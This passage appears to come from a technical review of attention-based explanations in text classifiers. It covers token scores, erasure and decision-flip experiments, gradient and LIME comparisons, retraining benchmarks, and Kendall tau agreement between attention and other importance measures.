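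The token scores in these tests came from training with learned attention. When Vashishth and colleagues also trained the IMDB classifier with equal weights, the loss in accuracy shrank from 6.3 points to 0.8. Sun and Lu made the weights nearly equal by dividing the attention scores by a very large constant before the softmax. With an LSTM encoder, raising this constant from 10 to 10,000 changed accuracy only from 87.8% to 88.4% on IMDB and from 81.7% to 81.4% on SST. In their simpler model, which attends directly to word embeddings, words strongly associated with one class ended up with larger token scores when the constant was large. Training can apparently make the token scores emphasize words that the attention weights would otherwise emphasize.

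Plain averaging does worse when only a few words matter. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) analyzes this case mathematically for one attention layer with a linear output. Setting the query to zero turns the layer into a plain average. Attention improves on the plain average when the query aligns with the direction that marks the informative tokens, because those tokens then get more weight. In such a text, the weights are correlated with the token scores, and shuffling the weights removes that correlation.

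### A constructed example in five words

Two versions of an example using the phrase "what a waste of time" show how much depends on the token scores. The numbers are constructed, not taken from a trained classifier. In both versions, "waste" starts with 0.80 of the attention and the other four words have 0.05 each. The new weights swap the values for "waste" and "what", which gives a JSD of 0.40 from the original weights.

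| | Similar token scores | One distinctive token score |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of "what", "a", "waste", "of", "time" | −4.2, −4.4, −5.5, −4.6, −4.8 | 0.2, 0, −7, 0, −0.3 |
| Output with 0.80 on "waste" | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Output with 0.80 on "what" | 0.013 | 0.45 |
| Change in the logit | 0.975 | 5.4 |
| Mean logit over all shuffles | −4.70 | −1.42 |
| Median change in output over all shuffles | 0.005 | 0.41 |
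| Least attention "waste" can have at exactly the same logit | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Least attention "waste" can have within ε = 0.01 | 0 | 0.59 |

Someone who saw only the original heatmap and output could hardly tell the two versions apart. In the first, moving the attention changes the probability by 0.008, which Jain and Wallace's search would accept. In the second, the same move takes the output almost to 0.5, although the decision is still negative. The logit changes by 0.75 × 1.3 = 0.975 in the first version and by 0.75 × 7.2 = 5.4 in the second. Both changes equal the bound because the attention moves from the lowest score to the highest.

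The last two rows distinguish exact from approximate equivalence. In both versions, the set of exactly equivalent distributions has dimension 3 and keeps most of the attention on "waste", the word with the most extreme score. Attention can vary more freely in the first version because of the tolerance of 0.01. Putting all the attention on "what" gives a prediction of 0.0148, just within 0.01 of the original, so every attention distribution passes the test. For this phrase, similar scores and saturation therefore matter far more than the number of dimensions.

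### Token scores in trained classifiers

The dimension count, the bound and the shuffling formulas are theorems that hold for every classifier with a linear output layer. Finding which column of the table a real text resembles requires measuring how far apart its token scores are and how close the output is to 0 or 1. Neither is hard to measure, since a token score is the product θ·h_t.

Jain and Wallace's film review probably resembles the first column. Its output was 0.01 and the median change under shuffling was 0.006, so at least half of the shuffles kept the logit below about −4. The review has about 50 words, and in most shuffles the largest weight falls on an ordinary one such as "movie" or "the". Unless the score for "waste" was enormous, the encoder must therefore have produced hidden states with strongly negative scores for many ordinary words too.

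Sun and Lu plotted token scores across the vocabulary, mainly for models that attend directly to word embeddings. Words that occur mostly in positive texts generally had positive scores, words from negative texts had negative scores, and neutral words scored near zero. This pattern looks more like the second column. But without an encoder, a word like "what" has the same score in every text, whatever the sentiment of the words around it, so these plots do not show how similar the scores are in models with an LSTM encoder.

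Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, argue that the hidden states in LSTM classifiers point in such similar directions that almost any attention distribution gives a similar weighted sum, and that the outputs then differ little. To measure this similarity, they computed the cosine between each hidden state in a text and the mean hidden state, then averaged the results. This average, which they call conicity, is 1 when all the hidden states point in the same direction. Across their datasets it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77. It was 0.68 for SST, against 0.25 for randomly directed vectors, and 0.69 for IMDB, against 0.08.

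High conicity is a plausible reason for similar token scores, but it does not measure them. Take two hidden states (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a conicity of 0.995. If the output vector θ is (0, 5), their token scores are 5 and −5, because the large component they share does not affect the scores. Training fits θ to whatever separates the classes, so this could plausibly happen in a trained classifier. High conicity also occurs where attention matters. The Diabetes classifier, which supplied Jain and Wallace's exception, has a conicity of 0.61, compared with 0.46 for Anemia. Mohankumar and colleagues tested the idea more directly by training encoders whose hidden states differ more.

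Vashishth and colleagues offer another explanation. They show that when a model has only one input text, its attention layer is a form of gating, in which a network scales each part of its input by a number computed from that input. The layer is no longer equivalent to gating when a second text serves as the query. They conclude that the weights in single-sequence tasks are not really attention and do not reflect the model's reasoning.

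The reduction is correct, but it does not explain why changing the weights has little effect, because a gate can have a large effect, as the second column of the table shows. The dimension count and the bound also hold when there is a query, provided that the output layer is linear. If disturbing the attention changes the logits much more in pair-sequence tasks, then by the bound, either more of the attention moved or the token scores are further apart. A second text may well make the token scores differ more, but the gating argument does not establish that.

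### Explanations that include the output layer

A heatmap of attention weights leaves out the token scores. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) work out what two other kinds of explanation contain that attention weights do not. They study a simplified transformer for binary classification with one attention layer. Each of its several heads computes its own attention distribution, using a query from a special classification token. The output is linear, with no skip connections or further non-linear layers. The model also has no recurrent encoder, so the vector that a head averages at each position depends only on the word there and its place in the text.

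Each head has its own token scores, and the model averages the results over the heads. Their first theorem gives the exact gradient of the output z with respect to a word's embedding. For a single head, written in token scores, it is:

α_t [ W_vᵀ W_ℓᵀ + ((s_t − z)/√d) W_kᵀ q ]

The matrices W_v and W_ℓ turn an embedding into a token score, and W_k produces the vector of length d that the head compares with the query q. The first term is the embedding's effect on the word's own score, with attention held fixed. The second is its effect through attention, which is zero when s_t equals z. Giving a word slightly more attention therefore changes the output only if its token score differs from the current weighted average, which is consistent with the bound.

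The second theorem concerns LIME, a method that repeatedly deletes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the outputs. Again with one head, the LIME weight of a word that occurs once is approximately 3/2 times the difference between α_t s_t and the same product for the placeholder that replaces deleted words. The proof assumes a long text in which no word repeats. It also assumes that the attention scores are bounded, so every attention weight shrinks towards zero as the text grows. The theorem does not cover a text in which one word keeps most of the attention.

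Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME capture more useful information than attention weights, because both account for the output layer. An attention weight is never negative, so it cannot show whether a word pushed the output up or down. In their example review, attention ranks "popular" as the most important word, but none of the other methods does.

They also point out that a word's attention does not affect its LIME weight if its token score is 0. Attention to such a word can still change the output. In the second version of the five-word example, "a" has a score of 0, but giving it 0.80 of the attention raises the output from 0.004 to 0.41 by taking that attention away from the word "waste".

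The theorems compare explanations of a fixed model and do not cover alternative attention distributions, and their exact form applies only to a single layer. Lopardo and colleagues report results for one negative review on a model with six layers and six heads. The correlation between first-layer attention and LIME weights was −0.42, or 0.67 when they ignored the signs. One review is too little to show how well the relation holds in deeper models.

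A heatmap of the product α_t s_t, which appears in both the LIME formula and the logit, would be more informative than one of α_t alone because it shows the direction of each contribution. But it would not be unique, since different products can give almost the same output. In the first version of the five-word example, the largest contribution is −4.40 from "waste" under the original weights and −3.36 from "what" under the new ones, while the output changes by only 0.008.

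## Erasing attended words and sentences

A heatmap ranks the words of a text. If the ranking is faithful, removing the top words should change the classifier's answer sooner than removing others. Serrano and Smith tested this by erasing hidden states from trained classifiers. They first erased one state at a time, then more and more of them until the classifier ranked a different class first.

### Setting weights to zero

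Like Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith kept the hidden states fixed and reran only the output layer with new attention weights. They erased items after the encoder because they were testing only how attention ranks the hidden states. To erase an item, they set its weight to 0 and divided the other weights by their sum so that they added up to 1 again. Without this rescaling, the averaged vector would shrink towards zero, which never happens in training, and that alone might change the output.

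The three-token text from earlier, with token scores −6, −4 and 0 and weights 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, shows the difference renormalising makes. Erasing the first token leaves weights of 0.1 and 0.2, which renormalise to 1/3 and 2/3. The logit rises from −4.6 to −1.33 and the probability of "positive" from 0.01 to 0.21. Without renormalising, the logit would rise to −0.4 and the probability to 0.40, and almost half of that rise in probability would come from the shrinkage in total weight.

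When only one item i loses its weight, the change in the logit is:

z′ − z = α_i (z′ − s_i)

The new logit z′ is the weighted average of the remaining token scores. Erasing an item therefore changes the logit by the item's attention weight times the gap between its score and z′. A large weight allows a large change, but the change is small if the item's score is close to z′.

### The models and the texts

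Serrano and Smith built on the hierarchical attention network of Yang and colleagues, which has two attention layers. The first averages the words of each sentence into a sentence vector, and the second averages the sentence vectors into a document vector. Serrano and Smith compared this design with a flat network that has a single attention layer over all the words. They erased items only at the last attention layer, which meant erasing sentences in the hierarchical models and words in the flat ones.

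Each design has three versions. The recurrent version uses bidirectional GRUs (gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM). The convolutional version combines each item with at most two neighbours on either side. The third version has no encoder, so in the flat model the attention layer averages plain word embeddings. The two designs therefore have six versions in total, which makes 24 classifiers across four datasets.

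| Dataset | Classes | Average words | Average sentences | Test texts | Accuracy of flat model in %: recurrent / convolutional / no encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 10 topics | 104 | 6.2 | 50,000 | 75.5 / 73.1 / 72.3 |
| IMDB | 10 ratings | 395 | 16.2 | 13,548 | 49.1 / 48.2 / 45.4 |
| Amazon | 5 ratings | 73 | 4.3 | 650,000 | 56.6 / 54.4 / 50.2 |
| Yelp | 5 ratings | 125 | 7.0 | 50,000 | 62.3 / 60.7 / 58.2 |

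The number of classes matters for this test. A binary sentiment classifier can be so confident that even a large change in the logit does not change its decision. The choice between eight and nine stars out of ten is much closer, as the accuracies of around 50% on IMDB suggest, so erasure should flip such decisions fairly easily.

### Erasing one item

In the first test, Serrano and Smith erased the item with the most attention, restored it, and then erased a different item chosen at random. For each erasure, they computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the original output distribution and the new one. They then subtracted the second JSD from the first, so a positive difference means that erasing the top item changed the output more.

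The difference was positive for the vast majority of texts. Where it was negative, it was usually close to zero and the two items had similar attention weights. The item with the most attention therefore seldom had clearly less effect than a random one. The exceptions were mostly in the hierarchical models for Yahoo Answers, where a random sentence sometimes had more effect despite having much less attention.

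The size of the difference is less favourable to attention, because erasing the top item often had almost no more effect than erasing the random one, even when the top item had 0.4 more attention. The difference grew only at larger gaps, when one item held most of the attention. This is partly because the JSD grows roughly with the square of a small change in probability. Moving a binary output from 0.50 to 0.60 gives a JSD of 0.005, and moving it to 0.55 gives about a quarter of that. A point near zero on these plots can therefore still represent a change of several percentage points.

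Decision flips don't have this problem. For the hierarchical recurrent models, Serrano and Smith report these percentages of test texts:

| Which erasure flips the decision | Yahoo Answers | IMDB | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that of the top sentence | 8.7 | 12.2 | 7.6 | 8.9 |
| Only that of the random sentence | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Each of the two | 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
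| Neither | 89.6 | 84.2 | 87.1 | 87.7 |

If attention ranks sentences correctly, the first row should be much larger than the second, which should be close to zero. The first row is 2.8 to 8.7 times as large, so the comparison supports attention's ranking on every dataset, though least clearly on Amazon. The flat recurrent models give much higher ratios, but their comparison is almost certain to favour attention because a word chosen at random from a few hundred usually has a tiny weight. By the formula above, erasing such a word can hardly change the logit.

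The last row surprised Serrano and Smith more. Amazon reviews average 4.3 sentences, yet erasing the sentence with the most attention left the decision unchanged in about 90% of reviews. They suggest that the evidence is spread over the text. For example, a question about sport may contain several sentences that are each enough to identify the topic. A recurrent encoder could also produce this result by copying the evidence from one sentence into the vectors of the others. Erasing single items cannot distinguish between these two causes.

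### Erasing items until the decision flips

If several items each support a decision, a fair test has to erase them together. Serrano and Smith reasoned that a good ranking should put at the top a small set of items whose removal would change the decision. Finding the smallest such set would mean trying every combination, and even a review of 16 sentences has 65,536 subsets. Instead, they erased items from the top of the attention ranking downwards until the decision flipped, and checked whether other rankings flipped it with fewer erasures. This comparison can show that a smaller set exists than the one at the top of the attention ranking, but it cannot rule one out.

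They compared four orders: random, by attention weight, by gradient, and by the product of gradient and attention weight. The gradient here is the rate at which the probability of the predicted class would rise if one attention weight rose and the others stayed fixed. Because the output layer is linear before its softmax, the gradient can be written in token scores. If c is the predicted class, p_k the probability of class k and s_{t,k} the token score of position t for class k, the gradient for position t is:

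p_c (s_{t,c} − Σ_k p_k s_{t,k})

The factor p_c is the same for every position, so the gradient order ranks items by how strongly their own token scores favour the predicted class over the alternatives, regardless of how much attention each item receives. The attention order ranks items by attention alone, and ranking by the product of gradient and attention uses both.

A constructed review of four sentences shows how far apart the orders can be. The classifier is binary, and a negative logit means a negative review:

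| Sentence | Attention weight | Token score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.45 | −0.2 | −0.09 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Third | 0.15 | −4 | −0.60 |
| Fourth | 0.10 | 3 | 0.30 |

The products add up to −0.15, so the classifier labels the review negative. In the attention order, erasing the first sentence moves the logit to −0.11. Erasing the second then moves it to −1.2, which makes the classifier more confident because that sentence was evidence for a positive label. Only the third erasure flips the decision. The gradient and product orders both begin with the third sentence, and erasing it alone flips the decision, with a logit of 0.53.

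With two classes and no bias term, the product order always flips the decision with the fewest possible erasures. Renormalising divides the logit by a positive number, which cannot change its sign, so the decision flips once the sum of the remaining products changes sign. Removing the largest products on the winning side first achieves this in the fewest steps. With five or ten classes, the product order is only an approximation, because the gradient averages over all the competing classes, while a flip requires just one of them to overtake the winner. Serrano and Smith therefore do not claim that either alternative is optimal. The arithmetic still suggests that the product order is a demanding standard, and that an attention ranking that needs many more erasures has missed smaller sets that would flip the decision.

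Erasing in order of attention usually flipped decisions sooner than erasing in random order, but in the models with encoders it often took far more erasures than the gradient or product order. In 10 of these 16 models, the gradient order needed fewer erasures than the attention order for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient order was faster for at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order was. The product order often needed slightly fewer erasures than the gradient order. So in these models, the gradient and product orders were better guides than the attention weights to which hidden states a decision depended on.

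The rankings also differ near the top, where a reader of a heatmap would look. Serrano and Smith added up the original attention weights of the items erased before the decision flipped. For most models, this total was often about 0.25 or more lower under the gradient and product orders than under the attention order. These orders therefore skipped some heavily weighted items that did little to support the decision.

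The gradient has no such advantage when only one item is erased. In 14 of the 24 models, erasing the item with the highest gradient flipped fewer decisions than erasing the item with the most attention. The difference is clearest in the flat model without an encoder on IMDB, where erasing the top item flipped 27.9% of decisions when items were ranked by attention, 11.4% by gradient, and 36.8% by product. A word with a very high token score but a tiny weight contributes almost nothing to the logit, so erasing it first has little effect. In all 24 models, erasing the top item by product flipped more decisions than erasing the top item by attention.

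The test's design puts attention at a disadvantage. The gradient and the product have a sign, so they rank evidence for the predicted class first and evidence against it last, which attention weights cannot do. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that someone could define importance more loosely, as influence towards any class, and on that definition the second sentence of the constructed review deserves its high rank. They had no good way to test this claim. However, people who use a heatmap to explain why a review was classified as negative usually read the dark words as reasons for that classification.

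### Recurrent, convolutional and missing encoders

Under every order, many decisions flipped very late. In several cases, the median text's decision did not flip until all or nearly all of its items had been removed. If the last remaining hidden state still gave the original class, Serrano and Smith replaced it with a vector of zeros, which produces the same class for every text. They excluded texts whose decisions still did not flip and texts with only one item.

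The late flips are most striking in the flat recurrent models, which often spread their attention over hundreds of words. A softmax typically gives a few words large weights and the rest very small ones, so someone reading a heatmap would think that a handful of words determined the decision. In many of these texts, the decision stayed the same after all the highlighted words were erased, and changed only after many of the low-weight words were erased too. Serrano and Smith conclude that the highlighted items were not the reason for the decision. This is slightly too strong, for the same reason as with Jain and Wallace's alternative weights: the decision did not need those items, but they still supplied most of the original weighted average. If a decision does depend on hundreds of hidden states, even a perfect ranking of them would be too long to use as an explanation.

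How many items must be erased to flip a prediction depends largely on the encoder. Serrano and Smith suspected that a recurrent encoder spreads evidence from a few informative words across the hidden states of many others, so the evidence remains after the informative words are erased. If so, predictions should flip after fewer erasures when the encoder carries information only a short distance, and after the fewest when there is no encoder. The flat models followed this order. Those with convolutional encoders needed far fewer erasures than those with recurrent ones, and the share of items to erase fell sharply in models without encoders.

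The hierarchical models show only a weak difference between recurrent and convolutional encoders. This is expected if the difference depends on distance, because a window of five sentences covers most of a seven-sentence review.

The encoder also matters when only the top item goes. The next table adds up the appendix figures of Serrano and Smith to give the percentage of decisions that flipped when they erased the item with the most attention:

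| Model | Yahoo Answers | IMDB | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, recurrent | 9.2 | 14.4 | 10.3 | 10.4 |
| Hierarchical, convolutional | 4.5 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 14.4 |
| Hierarchical, no encoder | 20.7 | 41.4 | 39.6 | 26.4 |
| Flat, recurrent | 9.3 | 14.6 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| Flat, convolutional | 7.2 | 17.5 | 8.1 | 12.9 |
| Flat, no encoder | 6.5 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 15.5 |

On the three review datasets, removing the encoder roughly doubles or quadruples the figures for the recurrent models. The pattern is less regular on Yahoo Answers, where the flat model's decisions flip least often without an encoder. Serrano and Smith note that words like "basketball" identify a topic much more clearly than "love" distinguishes a rating of eight from a nine, so the embeddings alone may be enough for very secure topic decisions.

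Without an encoder, attention also ranks items about as well as the gradient does, and sometimes better, although ranking by the product of the two still often flips the decision after fewer erasures than either alone. Attention's poor results with an encoder are therefore partly due to the hidden states it ranks. The encoder spreads evidence across them, so many can support the decision, and the few with the largest weights are no longer especially important.

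Early flips can also occur because a model's decisions are easy to change. In most cases, the random order also flipped decisions sooner in the models without encoders than in the models with encoders. The Amazon models are the most extreme example. Erasing one random sentence flipped 19.8% of decisions in the hierarchical Amazon model without an encoder, against 5.4% in the recurrent version. In the flat Amazon model without an encoder, most decisions flipped early, but between 0.5% and 12.4% of them, depending on the order, did not flip until more than half of the review's words were erased.

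Serrano and Smith attribute this brittleness to the word embeddings, which have to encode the decision alone when no encoder combines them first. Amazon has more than twice as many documents per distinct word as any of the other datasets, so each embedding has to work for many reviews with different ratings. Removing the encoder also lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 6.4 percentage points across the eight pairs of models. The comparison between encoders therefore reflects both less copying of evidence and less secure decisions. Reduced copying still looks like the main effect in the flat convolutional models, whose decisions flipped much sooner than those of the recurrent models, although they lost only 0.9 to 2.4 points of accuracy.

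### Erasing a weight and deleting a word

Erasing a word's attention weight leaves the word's influence on the other hidden states intact, whereas deleting the word from the text removes that influence and makes the attention layer compute new weights. The two operations give exactly the same result in a flat model without an encoder, because each word's attention score depends on that word alone and dropping one term from the softmax is equivalent to renormalising the other weights. With a convolutional encoder, deletion also changes the hidden states of a few neighbouring words, and with a recurrent encoder it can change those of all the remaining words.

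Whether to erase weights or words depends on the claim being tested. Erasing weights tests whether attention correctly ranks the inputs of the attention layer. The late flips of the recurrent models don't settle whether a heatmap correctly ranks the words in the text, because the encoder still processed the highlighted words.

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, repeated the decision-flip tests with deletion. They mainly propose a way to rescale attention so that it does better on such tests, but they also report results for ordinary attention, averaged over five datasets and five encoders. With additive attention, deleting the top word flipped 8.4% of decisions when words were ranked by attention, 8.2% when ranked by gradient, and 11.7% when ranked by their product. With dot-product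 attention, the figures were 5.4%, 6.9% and 8.2%.

The product again ranks first, and a single word again seldom decides the prediction. The top word evidently does not seem much more important when it is deleted than when only its attention weight is erased, although the two sets of figures come from different models and datasets. Other studies score each word's importance by the effect of deleting it and compare attention with those scores.

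### Inputs unlike the training data

All these tests can produce inputs unlike any in the training data, and the output may then change because the input is strange, whether or not the erased part mattered. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in an image classifier with 76.7% accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with a constant colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. When they trained the same architecture from scratch on images degraded in the same way, it reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the necessary information, so most of the drop came from the images' unfamiliar appearance.

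This problem affects Serrano and Smith's models less than it affects an image classifier with missing pixels. Their encoder always processes the intact text, and their output layer is linear, so the logits after erasure are still averages of token scores that the model computed for that text. The problem still arises in another form, because a position affects the training loss in proportion to its attention weight, so training does little to directly adjust the token scores of positions with tiny weights. After a test erases 99% of the attention, renormalising multiplies the remaining weights by 100, and the output depends entirely on scores that previously had little effect on it.

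Early flips could come from odd averages, particularly in the brittle Amazon models, but late flips are harder to dismiss this way. If the scores of positions that had received little attention were mostly noise, the decision should drift to one of the other four or nine classes once those positions dominated the average. It often stayed the same, which suggests that the encoder had carried real evidence to them.

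Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept the objection but think its usual form is confused. They argue that the cause of a particular trained model's drop in confidence is certain, because someone replaced part of the input and that model responds to the replacement by becoming less confident. Asking what would have happened if such inputs had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

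They argue instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data, but the model's output on unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on chance factors such as the random starting values of its parameters. In their example, a model is trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Testing it by replacing the word with a mask symbol compares each prediction with the model's output for the symbol alone, which nothing in the training data determined.

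Hase and colleagues make texts with missing words familiar to the model by adding to each training batch a second copy of every text, with the same label but between 50% and 95% of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. It also changed how good explanations appeared on one measure, the fall in the model's confidence when the supposedly important words are removed. For sets of words found by random search on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about a passage, the fall shrank from 55.8 points to 31.6. Hase and colleagues take this as a sign that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the earlier scores. Training on incomplete texts may also teach a model to rely on more words at once, which would also lower the score.

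The older remedy is to retrain the model. ROAR (remove and retrain), a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues, deletes the features that an importance measure ranks highest from every training and test example. It then trains new models on what is left and compares their accuracy with that of models trained after random deletions. On artificial data with 4 informative features out of 16, testing without retraining made even the worst possible ranking look informative. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until informative features were removed.

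Redundancy is a problem for this test too. In "The movie is great. I really liked it.", masking "great" leaves "liked", which a retrained model can use instead. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, therefore mask 10% of the words, retrain the model, use it to recompute the importance of the remaining words, and repeat. A faithful measure should rank "liked" as important once "great" is masked. On the Diabetes records, which contain many redundancies, gradients passed the test only in this recursive form.

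Hooker and colleagues concede that, after retraining, the model that loses accuracy is not the one that produced the heatmap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that ROAR scores have a persistent bias related to how blurred an importance map is. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) keeps the recursive procedure but avoids retraining by fine-tuning the model on masked texts beforehand, much as Hase and colleagues do, so that the test applies to the model people would use.

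Madsen and colleagues ran their test on LSTM classifiers with attention, using eight of Jain and Wallace's datasets, and on RoBERTa, a transformer, for which they evaluated only the gradient-based measures. No measure was consistently more faithful than the others, and the results depended on both the model and the task. Gradients had a steady advantage over attention in Serrano and Smith's models with encoders, but the two studies ranked different things. Serrano and Smith erased hidden states and used gradients of the output with respect to each attention weight. Madsen and colleagues masked words in the text and used gradients with respect to the words themselves, so their result concerns attention as a ranking of words.

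## Agreement of attention with gradient and leave-one-out importance

Jain and Wallace compared the ranking of a text's words by attention weight with two other importance rankings, one based on gradients and one on deleting each word in turn. They expected a faithful attention heatmap to agree at least roughly with both. In classifiers with an LSTM encoder, the agreement was weak.

### Two measures of a word's importance

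Gradient importance is how strongly the output responds to a very small change in a word's input. Jain and Wallace represent the word at position t by a vector with one entry for every word in the vocabulary. The entry for the word itself is 1, and all the others are 0. They take the derivative of the output ŷ with respect to the entry that is 1, and drop the sign:

g_t = |∂ŷ/∂x_{t,w}|, where w is the word at position t

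Raising this entry from 1 to 1.01 would lengthen the word's embedding by 1%. By the chain rule, g_t is therefore the absolute value of the dot product between the embedding and the gradient of the output with respect to that embedding. This product is called gradient × input. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) distinguishes it from the length of the gradient alone, which measures sensitivity, or how much the output would change if the word's vector changed. Gradient × input measures saliency, which also depends on the vector itself.

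A word can affect the output by changing the hidden states or by changing the attention weights. Jain and Wallace blocked the gradient from flowing through the attention layer, so g_t includes only the effect through the hidden states. They did this to measure how the output changes when a word changes slightly but its attention weight stays at the value shown in the heatmap. This choice is open to dispute, because a real change to the word would also change the attention.

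To measure leave-one-out importance, Jain and Wallace delete one word, rerun the whole classifier on the shorter text, and record the total variation distance (TVD) between the two predictions. Unlike the blocked gradient, this measure includes the word's effect on the prediction through the attention weights. They report comparable results for the two measures, which suggests that blocking the gradient did not cause the weak agreement with attention.

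### Kendall's τ

To compare two rankings, Jain and Wallace use Kendall's τ, which counts the pairs of words that both rankings put in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / (all pairs)

Suppose attention ranks the words of "a truly dull film" in the order "dull", "film", "truly", "a", and gradients rank them "dull", "truly", "a", "film". The two rankings order four of the six word pairs the same way and reverse the other two, "film" and "truly" and "film" and "a". So τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33.

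Identical rankings give τ = 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. The share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.33 means that about two thirds of the pairs are in the same order, compared with the half expected by chance.

### The correlations in 2019

The table gives the mean τ between attention and each measure. Cells with two values give one for each class, with the negative class first in the sentiment datasets. The averaging encoder is the simple projection that processes each word separately. SNLI is a natural language inference dataset with three classes, so its cells give ranges.

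| Dataset | Gradient, LSTM | Texts with a significant τ | Gradient, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.40 / 0.38 | 59% / 58% | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.34 / 0.33 |
| IMDB | 0.37 / 0.37 | 100% / 99% | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.30 / 0.31 |
| AG News | 0.42 / 0.35 | 93% / 81% | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.35 / 0.32 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08 / 0.13 | 31% / 48% | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.14 |
| Drug-reaction tweets | 0.45 / 0.45 | 74% / 77% | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.29 / 0.40 |
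| Diabetes | 0.47 / 0.38 | 100% / 100% | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.44 / 0.38 |
| Anemia | 0.42 / 0.43 | 100% / 100% | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.42 / 0.44 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 99% | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| SNLI | 0.36 to 0.42 | 46% to 57% | 0.53 to 0.59 | 0.43 to 0.44 |

With an LSTM encoder, attention and gradients put roughly 70% of word pairs in the same order on most of the classification datasets. On 20 Newsgroups, they agree on only 54% to 57% of pairs, which is hardly better than chance. For baseball posts, the correlation between attention and gradients has a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.15 across texts, so it must be negative for many of them.

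The column of significant correlations can be misleading because significance depends heavily on text length. If two rankings of T words are unrelated, τ varies around 0 with a standard deviation of √(2(2T + 5) / (9T(T − 1))). To be significant at the usual 5% level, τ must exceed about 0.33 in a 19-word sentence, 0.10 in a 179-word review and 0.03 in a 2,188-word hospital summary. SST and IMDB have almost the same mean τ, but τ is significant for fewer than 60% of the SST sentences and for nearly all the IMDB reviews. A significant τ in a long document shows only that the two rankings are not completely unrelated. Jain and Wallace also attribute the consistent significance on the hospital records to their length.

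### Why the averaging encoder agrees better

Jain and Wallace suspect that the weak agreement comes from contextualisation in the LSTM. Writing out the gradient supports this. For a binary classifier with predicted probability p and fixed attention, gradient importance is:

g_t = p(1 − p) · |Σ_u α_u θ·(J_{ut} e_t)|

Here e_t is the embedding of word t, and J_{ut} is the matrix of derivatives of the hidden state at position u with respect to that embedding. In an LSTM, word t influences the hidden states at many positions, so its importance depends on the attention at all of them. For example, if the encoder has carried information about "waste" into the hidden state at "was", then "waste" can have a high gradient importance because the classifier attends to "was".

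In the averaging encoder, word t influences only its own hidden state, so every term except u = t vanishes. Its projection ends with a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Leaving aside the projection's bias, lengthening an embedding by 1% then lengthens the hidden state by 1%, and the formula becomes:

g_t = p(1 − p) · α_t |s_t|

The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every word, so gradients rank words by attention weight times the size of the token score. Jain and Wallace therefore compare attention weights with an importance score that already includes them as a factor, and the correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 on the classification datasets are partly built in. The same holds for leave-one-out importance, because α_t is also a factor in the earlier formula for erasing one item, which applies to deletion in this model.

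Lopardo and colleagues note that the same factor in their gradient formula can partly explain why attention correlates with gradients, but warn that this may not hold in deeper models. The difference between the two encoders is therefore good evidence that contextualisation weakens the link between the attention at a position and the importance of the word there, but it is less useful for judging whether an LSTM heatmap identifies the most important words.

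### Do unimportant words distort the result?

Kendall's τ weights every pair of words equally, and most pairs in a long text consist of two unimportant words. If two rankings of a 115-word newsgroup post agree perfectly on the top five words and order the other 110 at random, their expected τ is only 0.09, close to the mean for baseball posts. Conversely, τ is still 0.8 if two rankings of a 20-word sentence are identical except that the top word in one is last in the other.

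Jain and Wallace write that attention agrees better with gradient and leave-one-out importance when a few words almost determine the positive class, as in Diabetes and the drug-reaction tweets. In their table, however, Kendall's τ is lower for diabetic patients (0.38) than for the others (0.47), even though shuffling the attention weights changed the output most for the diabetic patients. τ may miss agreement on the most important word, since full agreement on "diabetic" as the top word adds only about 0.001 to τ in a text of 1,858 words.

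Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words may lower τ artificially. One of their two replies is that τ is much higher with the averaging encoder, by about 0.375 on average for leave-one-out importance, although the texts contain just as many irrelevant words. This reply is not very strong, because with that encoder the shared factor α_t aligns the rankings even among the irrelevant words. An LSTM has no such constraint, so attention and gradients can rank words like "the" and "of" differently.

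A better reply to the objection that randomly ordered unimportant words lower the correlations is that, in the LSTM models, gradient and leave-one-out importance agree with each other more than either does with attention. On average, τ between gradients and leave-one-out is over 0.2 higher than τ between attention and leave-one-out, and about 0.25 higher than τ between attention and gradients. The one exception is SNLI, for leave-one-out importance. Gradients and leave-one-out evidently share an order that attention does not follow, since they would agree just as poorly with each other if all three measures ordered unimportant words at random.

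Gradient × input and leave-one-out importance should agree, because gradient × input is a linear estimate of the effect of shrinking a word's embedding to zero, which resembles deleting the word. Their agreement shows that attention weights measure something else, but it doesn't show how often the darkest words in an attention heatmap are the wrong ones.

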